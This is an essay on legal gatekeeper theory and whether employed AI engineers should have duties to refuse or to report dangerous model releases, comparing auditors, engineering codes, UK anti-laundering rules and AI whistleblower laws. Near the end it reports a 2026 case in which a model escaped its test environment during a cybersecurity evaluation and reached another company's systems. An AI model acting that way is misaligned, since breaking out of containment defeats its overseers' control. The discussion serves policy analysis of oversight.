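# Employed AI engineers as gatekeepers: duties to refuse and duties to report

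## Why the law enlists people who can withhold cooperation

A gatekeeper is a person who is not the primary wrongdoer but can stop the wrong by withholding cooperation that it needs. The primary wrongdoer is the party that decides on the harmful conduct and profits from it. Gatekeeper liability is legal liability for failing to stop someone else's wrong. Accountants, law firms and investment banks carry this liability for frauds by the companies that hire them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) counts gatekeeper liability among the most widely used strategies for controlling corporate wrongdoing. Lawmakers can create a refusal duty, which forbids the gatekeeper to go ahead, and a reporting duty, which obliges a person to tell a named recipient about the danger.

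If a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, decides to release a dangerous model, the company is the primary wrongdoer, and its engineers are among the people whose cooperation it needs. Lawmakers could in principle make those engineers liable for cooperating. It is uncertain whether liability would lead them to block a release, partly because scholars developed the theory of gatekeeping mostly for outside professionals rather than employees.

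### Liability on the company, and where it fails

The law usually responds to corporate harm with direct liability, which makes the primary wrongdoer pay. A company acts only through people, so in the United States most of this liability is vicarious, meaning the company answers for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, whether or not its managers were at fault. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a company can be liable for the crimes of its salesmen, clerical workers and truck drivers, even when they disobeyed express instructions.

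Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the literature, gives the economic case for holding employers liable for their employees' accidents. An employee who cannot pay for a large accident has too little reason to avoid it, and the employer has little reason to urge care if only the employee is liable. A company that bears the full cost will supervise its staff, reorganise dangerous work and do less of it. It can also find out who made the mistake more easily than an injured outsider, who may not know which of a thousand employees was at fault.

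Arlen and Kraakman also point out that if a company pays for all the harm it causes and its employees do as they are told, the employees will avoid the harm too, because the company will tell them to. On those assumptions, nobody needs engineers as gatekeepers, so the case for enlisting them depends on company liability failing to deter harm.

Corporate liability can fail to deter because the harm is larger than the company's assets or because the harm is hard to detect, and each problem makes the other worse. If H is the harm and p is the probability that the authorities detect the wrong and make the company pay, the penalty has to be H/p for the company's expected payment to equal the harm. Arlen and Kraakman use this formula. Suppose that a release would do $2 billion of harm and that p is one in five. The penalty then has to be $10 billion. If the company owns only $4 billion, a court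 can take no more than that, so the company's expected loss is $800 million, less than half the harm. Its shareholders do not make up the difference, because limited liability caps their loss at what they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman write in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that this cap is generally acknowledged to encourage excessive risk-taking. The richest AI developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, so the shortfall matters mainly for rare and very large harms.

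A company that monitors its employees closely will prevent some wrongs, but it will also produce evidence against itself when a wrong happens anyway. Kraakman reports Arlen's argument that a company under strict liability may therefore monitor too little, or not at all. For the same reason, an AI developer might hesitate to run a safety test if the results could later be used in court.

Managers may also gain from a risk that ruins the company. Kraakman's survey gives the example of senior managers who deceive investors to save their own jobs when bankruptcy is near. The company then pays the damages at its shareholders' expense, and the managers responsible may hardly feel them. Stock-based pay can have a similar effect. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the Columbia law professor John C. Coffee, Jr. said that equity rose from 5 percent of American chief executives' pay in 1990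 to 60 percent in 1999. A 1991 rule change let executives exercise a stock option and sell the shares on the same day, which rewarded some of them for a brief jump in the price, regardless of what happened afterward.

### The auditor who will not sign

Third-party liability extends legal responsibility beyond the primary wrongdoer to someone whose help the wrong requires. Auditors are a familiar example. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, explains that publicly traded companies in the United States must get an independent accountant's approval before they release their annual reports. Suppose a company's managers have recorded sales that never took place. They need the auditor's signature to publish the accounts. An auditor who finds the false sales and refuses to sign holds up the report, and investors start asking why. If the auditor signs anyway, the law can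 make the auditor pay part of what the investors lose.

Auditors also have their own reason to refuse. Investors cannot check a company's books themselves, so they rely on the auditor's reputation. Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) gives the example of a gatekeeper that vouches for a security at fifty dollars when it is worth twenty-five. The gatekeeper may profit from the false assurance now, but once investors find out, they will trust it less, and its assurances will be worth less to all its other clients.

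Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, lost its auditor in this way in 2024. Ernst & Young raised concerns in July about the company's governance and its internal controls over financial reporting, and the company appointed a special committee to investigate. In October the auditor resigned, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", according to The Star's *Super Micro Computer says Ernst & Young resigns as auditor, shares tank* (2024). The company's shares fell 33 percent on the day the news came out, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* (2024). Super Micro had already missed the deadline for its annual report and risked removal from the Nasdaq stock exchange, Fortune (2024) reported.

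The resignation did not show that the accounts were false. *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO* (Wollman and Ford, 2024) reports that the committee's review found no evidence of misconduct, although it recommended new financial and legal leadership. The company had needed less than three weeks after disclosing the resignation to announce a new auditor, BDO. BDO concluded that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, as quoted in NBC Connecticut's *Super Micro Computer shares surge 12% after company files delayed financials*. Supermicro (2025) announced in February that it had filed the late reports without restating any earlier ones. Ernst & Young had complained that it could no longer rely on what management told it, not that it had found a false number. Its departure still hurt the company, even though BDO later approved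 the accounts.

The opposite error is more notorious. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Coffee's figures in Knowledge at Wharton, Andersen had 2,300 audit clients and $9 billion in revenue, of which Enron paid $100 million, or about 1.1 percent. An auditor that cared about its reputation should have dropped such a client rather than sign bad accounts. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, calls the case a paradigm of "gatekeeper failure".

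Part of his explanation is money. By 2000 a typical large company paid its auditor three times as much for consulting as for the audit, so an auditor who upset the managers could lose far more than the audit fee. He also points to two legal changes. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended liability for "aiding and abetting" in securities lawsuits, which had been the main claim against auditors, and the next year Congress made class actions harder. Companies corrected published earnings an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, and 156 times in 2000. Several things changed in that decade, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. But they fit his view that auditors grew more compliant as refusing put more of their income at risk and the legal risk of consenting fell.

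Concern for reputation, then, does not always keep gatekeepers honest. Partnoy thinks scholars had trusted it too readily. Many doubted that it would keep a company honest but assumed it would keep the company's auditor or bank honest. He proposed making gatekeepers pay an agreed share of any fraud damages, such as ten percent, even if they had investigated carefully.

### Kraakman's question

The general theory is about forty years old. Ganuza and Gómez (2005) trace it to a 1984 article by Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman and to a 1986 article by Kraakman. Another 1984 paper by Kraakman, *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls*, approached the idea by looking at the failing company. As he later summarized it, personal liability for managers is mostly a backup for when a company cannot pay, because companies with enough money protect their managers through insurance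 or indemnification (the company's payment of their legal costs and damages). Sometimes, however, the law forbids that protection, or extends liability to outside directors and accountants. Kraakman called this the "gatekeeper strategy", and it was meant to supplement the company's liability where that was too weak.

So the idea covered some insiders from the beginning, but they were top managers and directors, who have authority over what the company does.

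Two years later, Kraakman (1986) asked in general terms, in *Gatekeepers*, when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but who might be able to prevent it. His examples range from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire immigrants without a right to work. The law enlists such people as "de facto cops on the beat", a metaphor he credited to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He answered with a set of conditions, because this way of enforcing the law costs money and can fail like any other.

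### Why an employed engineer fits awkwardly

An auditor that refuses one client keeps the others. Losing Enron would have meant losing about one percent of Andersen's revenue, whereas an engineer has one employer and loses the whole salary if dismissed. Even for auditors, Tuch lists financial dependence on the companies they watch as a well-recognised flaw of the system. *The New Gatekeepers* describes the reverse case, in which regulators have required large companies such as Facebook and Pfizer to police the smaller businesses they deal with. Refusals by these companies carry great force because the smaller businesses need them, whereas an engineer who refuses an employer is the dependent party.

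Reputation does little to help an engineer who refuses. Investors see the auditor's name on a report and notice when it disappears, but users of an AI model do not know who switched it on. A few researchers are famous enough for a refusal to make the news, but most engineers could refuse without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

The engineer also works inside the primary wrongdoer, and the law already treats much of what an employee does at work as the company's own act. Kraakman observes that a company controls an employee mainly by threatening to fire them, and that a gatekeeper's main power is to withhold services. An engineer with a duty to refuse would have to withhold work from an employer that can fire them.

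The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whose work Kraakman surveys, favour fines and even imprisonment for some employees, because the worst penalty an employer can impose on a careless worker may be too mild when the harm is very large. This older argument assumes that the employer wants the worker to take more care, so it doesn't fit a dangerous release, where the employer wants the engineer to go ahead.

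Engineers are close to the facts. Auditors depend on what managers show them, and Partnoy cites an indictment alleging that managers at Aurora Foods fooled their auditors with a second set of books. An engineer may learn of a failed safety test the day it happens, long before a regulator or a court could.

### From a proposed training run to a public release

Which engineers could block a dangerous model depends on how a company develops its models. Developers differ in the details and often repeat stages, but they usually work in roughly this order.

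1. Researchers propose a training run. They use small experiments to predict how a larger model would perform, and ask for computing time. Research leaders and executives approve the run, because it will occupy expensive chips for weeks or months.
2. Data engineers collect and filter text, computer code and images. Infrastructure engineers link thousands of chips together and write the software that will run the training.
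3. The run begins. The software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting its training data. Engineers watch for faults and restart from a saved copy when something breaks.
4. Other teams train the model further, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and declines dangerous requests.
5. Evaluation engineers and safety researchers test it. They may check whether it can help someone break into a computer network, or whether users can talk it out of its refusals. Some developers bring in outside testers as well. The testers compare the results with any limits in the company's safety policy.
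6. Executives decide whether to launch, usually with advice from safety, legal and product staff. They can approve the release, order more safeguards and another test, or wait.
7. Release engineers carry out the launch. They copy the weights to the machines that will answer users, connect the filters and monitoring, and open access, often to a small group first. If something goes wrong, they can withdraw the model again.

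Executives who approve a launch rarely carry it out themselves, so a release engineer could act as a gatekeeper. Suppose a finished model fails the safety team's test because it can help users attack computer networks, but an executive decides to release it on the planned date anyway. The release engineer did not run the test but knows the model failed, and her manager tells her to start the launch. The company needs someone to do this, much as a company with false accounts needs an auditor's signature. But it does not need her in particular, because several of her colleagues have the same access to the release system and could launch the model instead.

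## Refusal duties and reporting duties compared

The release engineer might stop the launch by refusing to carry out her manager's order or by telling someone who has the power to forbid the launch. Kraakman's 1986 article treats these as different strategies, gatekeeping and whistleblowing. Lawmakers who want to enlist engineers have to decide which to require, because a person can do either without the other.

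### What each duty demands

Under Kraakman's definition, gatekeepers must be "able to disrupt misconduct", so their refusal to help has to hinder the wrongdoer. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, quotes Kraakman's account of what gatekeepers usually supply, "a specialized good, service, or form of certification" that the wrongdoing needs to succeed. Partnoy takes Kraakman to mean that the certification is the gate, but complains that legal scholars are not entirely clear about which gate a gatekeeper keeps or who is on either side of it.

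An auditor can act as a gatekeeper by withholding a signature. A release engineer signs nothing, so she could act as one only by refusing to do work, such as copying the weights, that the company cannot easily get from someone else.

A refusal duty forbids a person to perform, approve or assist specified work, and penalizes a person who does so. A release engineer would satisfy it by taking no part in the launch, and she would not have to tell a regulator why. She would satisfy a reporting duty by sending the report to the named recipient, inside or outside the company, and she could then start the launch without breaching that duty. Legal protection for people who refuse or report differs from both duties because it leaves the choice to them.

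### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman did not think that everyone who could refuse should have a duty to refuse. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that he set:

1. There is serious misconduct that "practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. Private incentives to block it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
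4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties can fail against wrongdoers whom nobody can identify or find, who are too drunk to weigh the consequences, or who have few assets. Hu gives these examples when applying the conditions to people who hand over other people's personal data. None of them describes a large AI developer, and Hu expects direct liability to work better against an established organisation, which has a reputation to lose and money to pay with, and whose own workers may expose it. If that is right, the case for making engineers refuse has to rest on the very large or well-hidden harms that company liability fails to deter.

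The condition about private incentives is hard to check. If engineers already refused dangerous work out of conscience or professional pride, a legal duty would add burdens and change little. Such refusals seldom become public, so nobody knows how often engineers refuse now.

Reliability is the condition that an employed engineer is least likely to meet. Hu faces a similar problem with personal data, since a wrongdoer can always turn to people who are "less vigilant or more corruptible". She answers that individuals who cannot prevent misuse alone may prevent it together, because someone who needs data from many people will have too little if enough of them refuse. This answer does not apply well to a model launch, because a company needs only one willing person with the right access to release the model.

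Detection looks more promising. The release engineer already knows that the model failed its test, but a data engineer would have to investigate other teams' work to find out, months after finishing her own part.

Kraakman also took into account the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent people, including friction in the gatekeeper's other relationships. Under requirements of this kind, gatekeeper liability has to deter wrongdoing more efficiently than penalties on the company or the guilty individuals would. Tuch thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, to show to policymakers who are wary of new liability.

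A reporting duty makes the reliability condition easier to meet, because the engineer doesn't have to be able to stop the release herself as long as the recipient of her report can.

### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman described two forms of gatekeeper, the bouncer and the chaperone. As Zittrain summarises them, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad by some simple measure, while a chaperone monitors and influences a client's conduct over a long, close relationship. Zittrain adds the whistleblower as a third form. This stretches the term, because a whistleblower who reports and keeps working has not withheld cooperation.

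A release engineer could act as a bouncer under a rule that no one may launch a model without a signed evaluation report. She would refuse if the report was missing, without having to judge the model herself. A safety researcher who works with a model for months is better placed to be a chaperone. She can ask for another test or object to a weak safeguard, and she may get the problem fixed long before anyone has to refuse. Zittrain points out that lawyers and accountants suit this role because they learn their clients' businesses and it is their job to know the rules. A safety researcher may know the model just as well, but there are fewer settled rules for her to know.

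Two early internet cases that Zittrain recounts show how a duty can discourage people from looking for problems. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, because it believed (wrongly, according to Zittrain) that CompuServe could not screen user uploads. CompuServe escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a rival service that did screen messages, to the stricter standard of a publisher for a message about an investment bank. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive in future. Congress overrode the decision the following year.

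If a refusal duty applied only to people who knew of a danger, engineers could likewise avoid the duty by leaving the evaluation report unread. A bouncer's rule prevents this because it depends on whether a document exists, not on what the engineer has learned. It would stop the launch of an untested model but allow the launch of one that had passed a poor test.

### Knowing and suspecting

Lawmakers have reason to require stronger evidence for a duty to refuse than for a duty to report, because a mistaken refusal holds up lawful work, while a mistaken report mostly takes up some of the recipient's time. Hu would require individuals to withhold personal data only when they know of facts indicating that the requester is highly likely to misuse it or help others misuse it.

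Some scholars would set a much lower threshold for reporting. In a 2016 proposal that Tuch examines, Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels would require accountants, law firms and investment banks to tell a regulator whenever they suspect a client of wrongdoing. Once they had reported, they would not have to do anything more to disrupt the client's plans. Tuch sees advantages in this. Gatekeepers would find it harder to escape a duty based on suspicion by staying ignorant, and they would have to act early, before they become loyal to the client. The reports would also go to a single regulator, who can call on extra expertise when each gatekeeper understands only part of a transaction.

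Gadinis and Mangels would give people who report in good faith immunity from lawsuits arising from the information they provide. Tuch illustrates a difficulty with this using an underwriter, a bank that helps a company sell its shares to investors, which suspects fraud early and tells the regulator. Broad immunity would give the bank less reason to keep investigating after it reports. With narrow immunity, the bank would still have to investigate, perhaps more thoroughly than before, because its own report shows that it had noticed warning signs.

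Suppose an engineer with both duties reports a failed test to a regulator, and her manager then repeats the order to launch the model. With broad immunity, she can launch it without penalty. With narrow immunity, her report is evidence that she knew of the danger, so she may be worse off than a colleague who kept quiet and later claimed ignorance. Lawmakers could avoid both results by giving immunity only to people who report and then stop work.

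Tuch nevertheless supports the proposal. He would extend it to encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information, because they might not suspect anything until they combine what they know.

### The duties side by side

| | Refusal duty | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Act that satisfies it | Not performing, approving or assisting the specified work | Telling the named recipient about the specified conduct or danger |
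| When it works | Before or during the work, while the company still needs the person's cooperation | Before or after the harm, while the recipient can still prevent, limit or punish it |
| Knowledge it needs | Under a simple rule, that a required document is missing; under a general rule, strong evidence of danger | A suspicion can be enough |
| Dependence on someone else acting | None, if nobody else can do the work | Complete: the recipient must take the report seriously and have the power to act |
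| If one colleague defects | One colleague who does the work can defeat everyone else's refusal | One colleague who stays silent does not stop another's report |
| Trust inside the company | Managers know who refused, and may give sensitive work to more compliant staff | Managers may not know who will report, and may share less information with everyone |

If any one of ten engineers can start a launch, all ten must refuse to prevent it, but one engineer who knows about a failed test can report it even if the other nine say nothing. A report from one person may carry less weight than a report from ten, and the company may call that person a crank, but the regulator still has something to investigate.

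*A Public Calling for Private Employees*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, repeats the claim that private sector employees are "the single most significant source for detecting and preventing crime". The claim comes from a study of American states' whistleblowing policies, so it supports a duty to report better than a duty to refuse. The article argues that legal scholars have paid least attention to low- and mid-level employees whose work has nothing to do with law, a group that includes most engineers at an AI company.

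However, reporting may damage trust more than refusing does. *Inside Lawyers* (Kim, 2016) asks whether a company's own lawyers should behave like close friends of its senior managers or have an obligation to disrupt serious misconduct by those managers, including the chief executive. Managers have reason to prefer friends, because they will speak more freely to someone who will not report them. They could become similarly guarded with engineers. A company that expects any of its staff to go to a regulator can restrict test results to a small group, leaving fewer people who know enough to report or refuse. An engineer who refuses does so openly, and the manager can respond by fixing the problem.

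### Escalating, resigning and withdrawing noisily

Internal escalation means taking a concern up the company's chain of authority. It is often sensible to start there, since a senior executive may not have heard about a failed test. But an engineer who complains to her manager's manager and then launches the model has not refused, and she has not reported either, unless the law names that person as a recipient. Some lawyers do have a legal duty to report internally. Under rules that Congress ordered in 2002, after Enron's collapse, lawyers who represent American public companies before the securities regulator must report evidence of serious violations to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive, and go higher if they get no proper response. The weakness of this duty is that the people who receive the report may be the ones who decided on the misconduct.

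A silent resignation satisfies a refusal duty, because someone who has left cannot carry out the launch. But it may achieve nothing else, since the company can give the task to a colleague and the public learns at most that an engineer has changed jobs. The company also loses a person who was willing to object, so the next dangerous launch may meet less resistance.

Lawyers use the term "noisy withdrawal" for leaving in a way that warns outsiders without giving them the details, as Ernst & Young did when it resigned from Super Micro. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring lawyers to make a noisy withdrawal when a company ignored their internal warnings about a serious and continuing violation. An outside lawyer would have had to stop representing the company and tell the Commission that this was for professional reasons. A lawyer employed by the company could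 have kept the job, but would have had to stop work on the matter and disown any tainted document already filed with the Commission. In 2003 the Commission adopted the rules on internal reporting but not the noisy withdrawal requirement.

The proposal for employed lawyers is a useful model for engineers because it would let an employee refuse a task without giving up a salary. But a withdrawal is noisy only if outsiders learn of it. American public companies have to announce a change of auditor, while an AI developer does not have to announce that a release engineer has stopped working on a launch. Her withdrawal would be noisy only if the law gave her someone to notify, and she would then have both a refusal duty and a limited reporting duty.

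### An engineers' code that contains both duties

Engineers in older fields have long had duties both to refuse and to report. The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association whose members include designers of bridges, buildings and water systems, has a code of ethics that requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. The same part of the code requires them to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property.

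Suppose an engineer calculates that a footbridge needs thicker steel, but her manager decides to use thinner steel to save money. Under the code, she may not approve the drawings if they do not meet the standard. If the manager's decision puts pedestrians at risk, she must also notify the employer or client and, where appropriate, an outside body such as the city's building department. Another provision requires both refusal and reporting when a client or employer insists that an engineer complete or sign plans that do not conform. The engineer must then withdraw from the project and notify the proper authorities.

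The duty not to approve depends on a published standard, so the engineer can check the drawing against it without predicting whether anyone will be hurt. The duty to notify applies when there is danger and the engineer has been overruled. An engineer might therefore have to refuse a drawing with a harmless defect without having to report it, or have to report a danger that no standard covers.

The notification duty partly makes up for the limits of refusal. If the manager finds a more compliant engineer to approve the footbridge, the building department still knows about the steel. But under the code, the engineer must work out which authority is appropriate, which is easier for a footbridge than for an AI model. The code also comes from a professional society, so it has the force of law only where a state's licensing rules contain similar terms.

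An evaluation engineer at an AI company would find the rule on approvals difficult to apply. She can say that a model failed a test, but she cannot say that its release documents do not conform unless someone has set a standard for them. Without a standard, a ban on approving bad documents depends on her own opinion of the risk, and her manager can respond with a different opinion.

### Reporting a suspicion and waiting for consent

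Britain's money-laundering law is a hard case for the distinction between refusing and reporting, because a report can also stop the work. Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires people who work in banks, accountancy firms and certain other businesses to report as soon as they can if they learn or come to suspect through their work that someone is laundering money. Failing to report is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence also covers people who had reasonable grounds for suspicion but failed to notice.

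Suppose a bank employee receives an instruction to send £400,000 abroad from a small café's account and suspects that the money comes from drug sales. The procedure would usually be as follows.

1. The employee reports the suspicion to the bank's nominated officer, a colleague whom the bank has appointed to receive such reports.
2. The nominated officer considers the report. If the officer shares the suspicion, section 331 requires a report to the National Crime Agency, the national police body for serious crime.
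3. The bank asks the agency for consent to make the payment. Making it without consent could be money laundering in its own right, which carries up to 14 years in prison.
4. The agency has seven working days to answer. If it does not refuse within that time, section 335 lets the bank treat the silence as consent and make the payment.
5. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order over the money. Since 2017 a court has been able to extend this period by up to 186 days.

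Section 336 makes it a crime for the nominated officer to let a suspicious payment through before these steps are complete. Other provisions forbid staff from tipping off the customer.

The employee has a duty to report and a temporary duty to refuse, which come from different parts of the Act. The duty to report applies even when nobody has asked the employee to move any money. The duty to refuse comes from the laundering offences, and consent ends it.

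Combining the two duties fixes a weakness in each. An ordinary report may sit unread while the harm occurs, but this one delays the payment while the agency reviews it, up to a limit. When one employee refuses, a colleague may ordinarily do the work instead, but here the nominated officer knows about the suspicion and can block the account across the whole bank. The employee does not have to prove the suspicion. In R v Da Silva (2006), the Court of Appeal said that suspecting something means thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true.

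With a threshold that low, businesses file several hundred thousand suspicion reports a year, although they seek consent to a transaction in only a minority of them. Kraakman's concern about costs to innocent third parties fully applies here, because customers can lose money while they wait. Jayesh Shah, an HSBC customer, sued the bank for more than $300 million that he said he lost because it delayed his payments while it reported its suspicions and waited for consent. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2012, after the bank had spent years defending it.

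An AI law could use the same procedure. An engineer who suspected that a model was dangerous would report it, and the company would have to hold the release until a regulator consented or a deadline passed. The deadline would prevent a regulator from blocking a product by failing to answer. But in the British scheme the primary wrongdoer is usually a customer. The bank risks prosecution if it helps the customer, so it has reason to appoint a capable nominated officer and listen to its staff. In a dangerous release the primary wrongdoer is the employer, and an officer appointed by the company would be judging the company's own plans. The engineer would therefore need a way to report directly to the regulator, and the pause would start when the regulator received the report.

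The regulator would also need staff who could judge a model within the time allowed. Police investigators can often learn something about a payment from bank records and criminal files in seven working days. Repeating a company's safety tests could take longer. If the regulator regularly ran out of time, the pause would only delay releases, which would then go ahead unexamined.

### The Medicare portal incident

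The other hard case is an incident involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It occurred in June 2026, but nobody at the company knew about it until August. OpenAI disclosed it to the Australian government on 10 September.

A refusal duty could have prevented the incident only if it had applied to someone in June or earlier. A duty based on knowledge of danger probably would not have applied by then, because the company did not learn of the incident until August, and an engineer cannot refuse to take part in something she has no reason to expect. A bouncer's rule, which bans starting work without a specified safeguard, might have worked better. If that safeguard was missing when the work began, the rule would have applied to the person who started it, whether or not she foresaw any trouble with a Medicare portal. But the rule would have helped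 only if its drafters had thought of the right safeguard beforehand.

A reporting duty could have applied from August, when OpenAI found out about the incident. The Australian government learned of it between 10 and 40 days later, depending on the day in August that OpenAI found out. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours, where feasible, to notify a regulator once they become aware of a personal data breach. This incident may not have counted as such a breach, but the same time limit would have brought the disclosure forward by between one week and a little over five weeks. Australian officials could have used that time to examine the portal. However, an earlier report might have contained less, because a company needs time to work out what happened.

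If the 72-hour deadline applied only to the company, its executives would decide when the company had become aware of the incident and what to disclose. If an engineer who discovered the incident had her own duty to report it, she would have to tell the government even if her managers wanted to wait. Her duty would matter more if they were delaying for their own convenience than if they were using the time to investigate.

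A British-style rule could have added a pause in August. Once the engineer reported the incident, the company would have had to suspend the kind of work that led to it until the authority consented or the deadline passed. The pause might have prevented a repetition during the investigation, though it could not have undone what happened in June.

These rules could have shortened the gap of at least a month between June and August only if someone at the company had already noticed something odd. In that case, a duty to report suspicions might have revealed the incident sooner. Otherwise, the law would have had to require someone to search for incidents, and the cost of searching would affect whether the requirement met Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers can detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

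## What current law asks of AI engineers and what it protects

The law can penalize engineers who fail to refuse work or report a problem, or it can protect those who choose to do so. This gives four categories: duties to refuse, duties to report, rights to refuse, and rights to report. The table shows what each category contained for AI engineers at the end of 2026.

| | Duty: the law penalizes an engineer who does not act | Right: the law stops the employer from punishing an engineer who acts |
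|---|---|---|
| Refusing | **Refusal duty.** The main AI statutes impose none on individual engineers | **Refusal right.** California protects refusals to break the law; New York also protects refusals of dangerous work |
| Reporting | **Reporting duty.** AI statutes put this on companies | **Reporting protection.** Several laws offer it, with different limits on who may report, what and to whom |

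### Duties fall on the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no penalty for an engineer who knew of an incident and did not report it.

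New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers. The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for models on the "provider", normally the company that places the model on the market under its own name.

Lawmakers have turned to outsiders to check AI companies' work. California's governor signed two such laws in September 2026, according to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 813 creates a system for certifying outside evaluators of AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would make large developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them twice a year. The organization's lead partner would sign each report. If the organization determined that a developer's failure to comply posed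 an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the Attorney General.

The draft would place a reporting duty on an outside professional, much like the auditors in Kraakman's theory, but with little liability behind it. The organization would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its own willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The assessments would also happen on a fixed schedule, so a developer could release a model between them without waiting for sign-off.

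Engineers have the same legal duties as everyone else. A person who knowingly helps to commit a crime can be guilty of it, so an engineer who knows that her employer's plan is criminal has to refuse to take part. This duty does little to prevent the release of a dangerous model, because releasing one is not generally a crime. A company can also require its staff to report failed tests internally, but the company decides whether to enforce that requirement.

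### Who may report, what and to whom

Engineers have more protection when they report than when they refuse, although how much depends on the details. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). The EU's AI Act extended the 2019 whistleblower directive to cover violations of the Act from 2 August 2026. The main US federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792 in the Senate.

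| | SB 53 (California) | EU whistleblower directive | S.1792 (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What | A specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
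| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The company's internal channel or an outside authority, in either order; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |

SB 53 covers the fewest people. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, while a data engineer who comes across a failed test probably does not. An older law, Labor Code section 1102.5(b), protects all California employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, but it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

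Under SB 53, the danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An engineer who feared that a model would kill ten people would therefore need to find a violation to report instead.

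Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the standard in S.1792 because it has no such threshold. They give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing American law would have protected them, because the federal statute that covers warnings of danger applies only to government workers, and most state laws cover only reports of illegality. In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also complained that whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

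LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, considers the coverage of dangers the most important feature of S.1792. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to its wording. To be protected, an engineer would have to report a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that she would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as its response. They want Congress to delete the phrase.

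Their objection is sound, but they may overstate the burden. S.1792 also protects information about conduct that the engineer "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. The phrase would most harm someone who reports before the company has had time to respond.

The EU directive may be no narrower in practice than S.1792, even though it has no separate category for dangers, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that releases a model despite a serious unaddressed danger has probably breached that duty. An engineer who reports the release needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and she can go to the authorities without trying her employer first. She can also go to the public if the authorities do not act in time, or if she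 has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent. But member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, and an engineer in San Francisco probably could not use it to challenge her dismissal there, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

The people best placed to notice a danger may not work for the developer. Developers often let outside organisations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. Gitau and colleagues read S.1792 as giving a researcher at such an organisation no protection against the developer, because she is neither its employee nor its contractor. They point to the whistleblower provision that Congress passed after Enron, which originally covered employees of publicly traded companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary,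 and Congress had to amend the statute.

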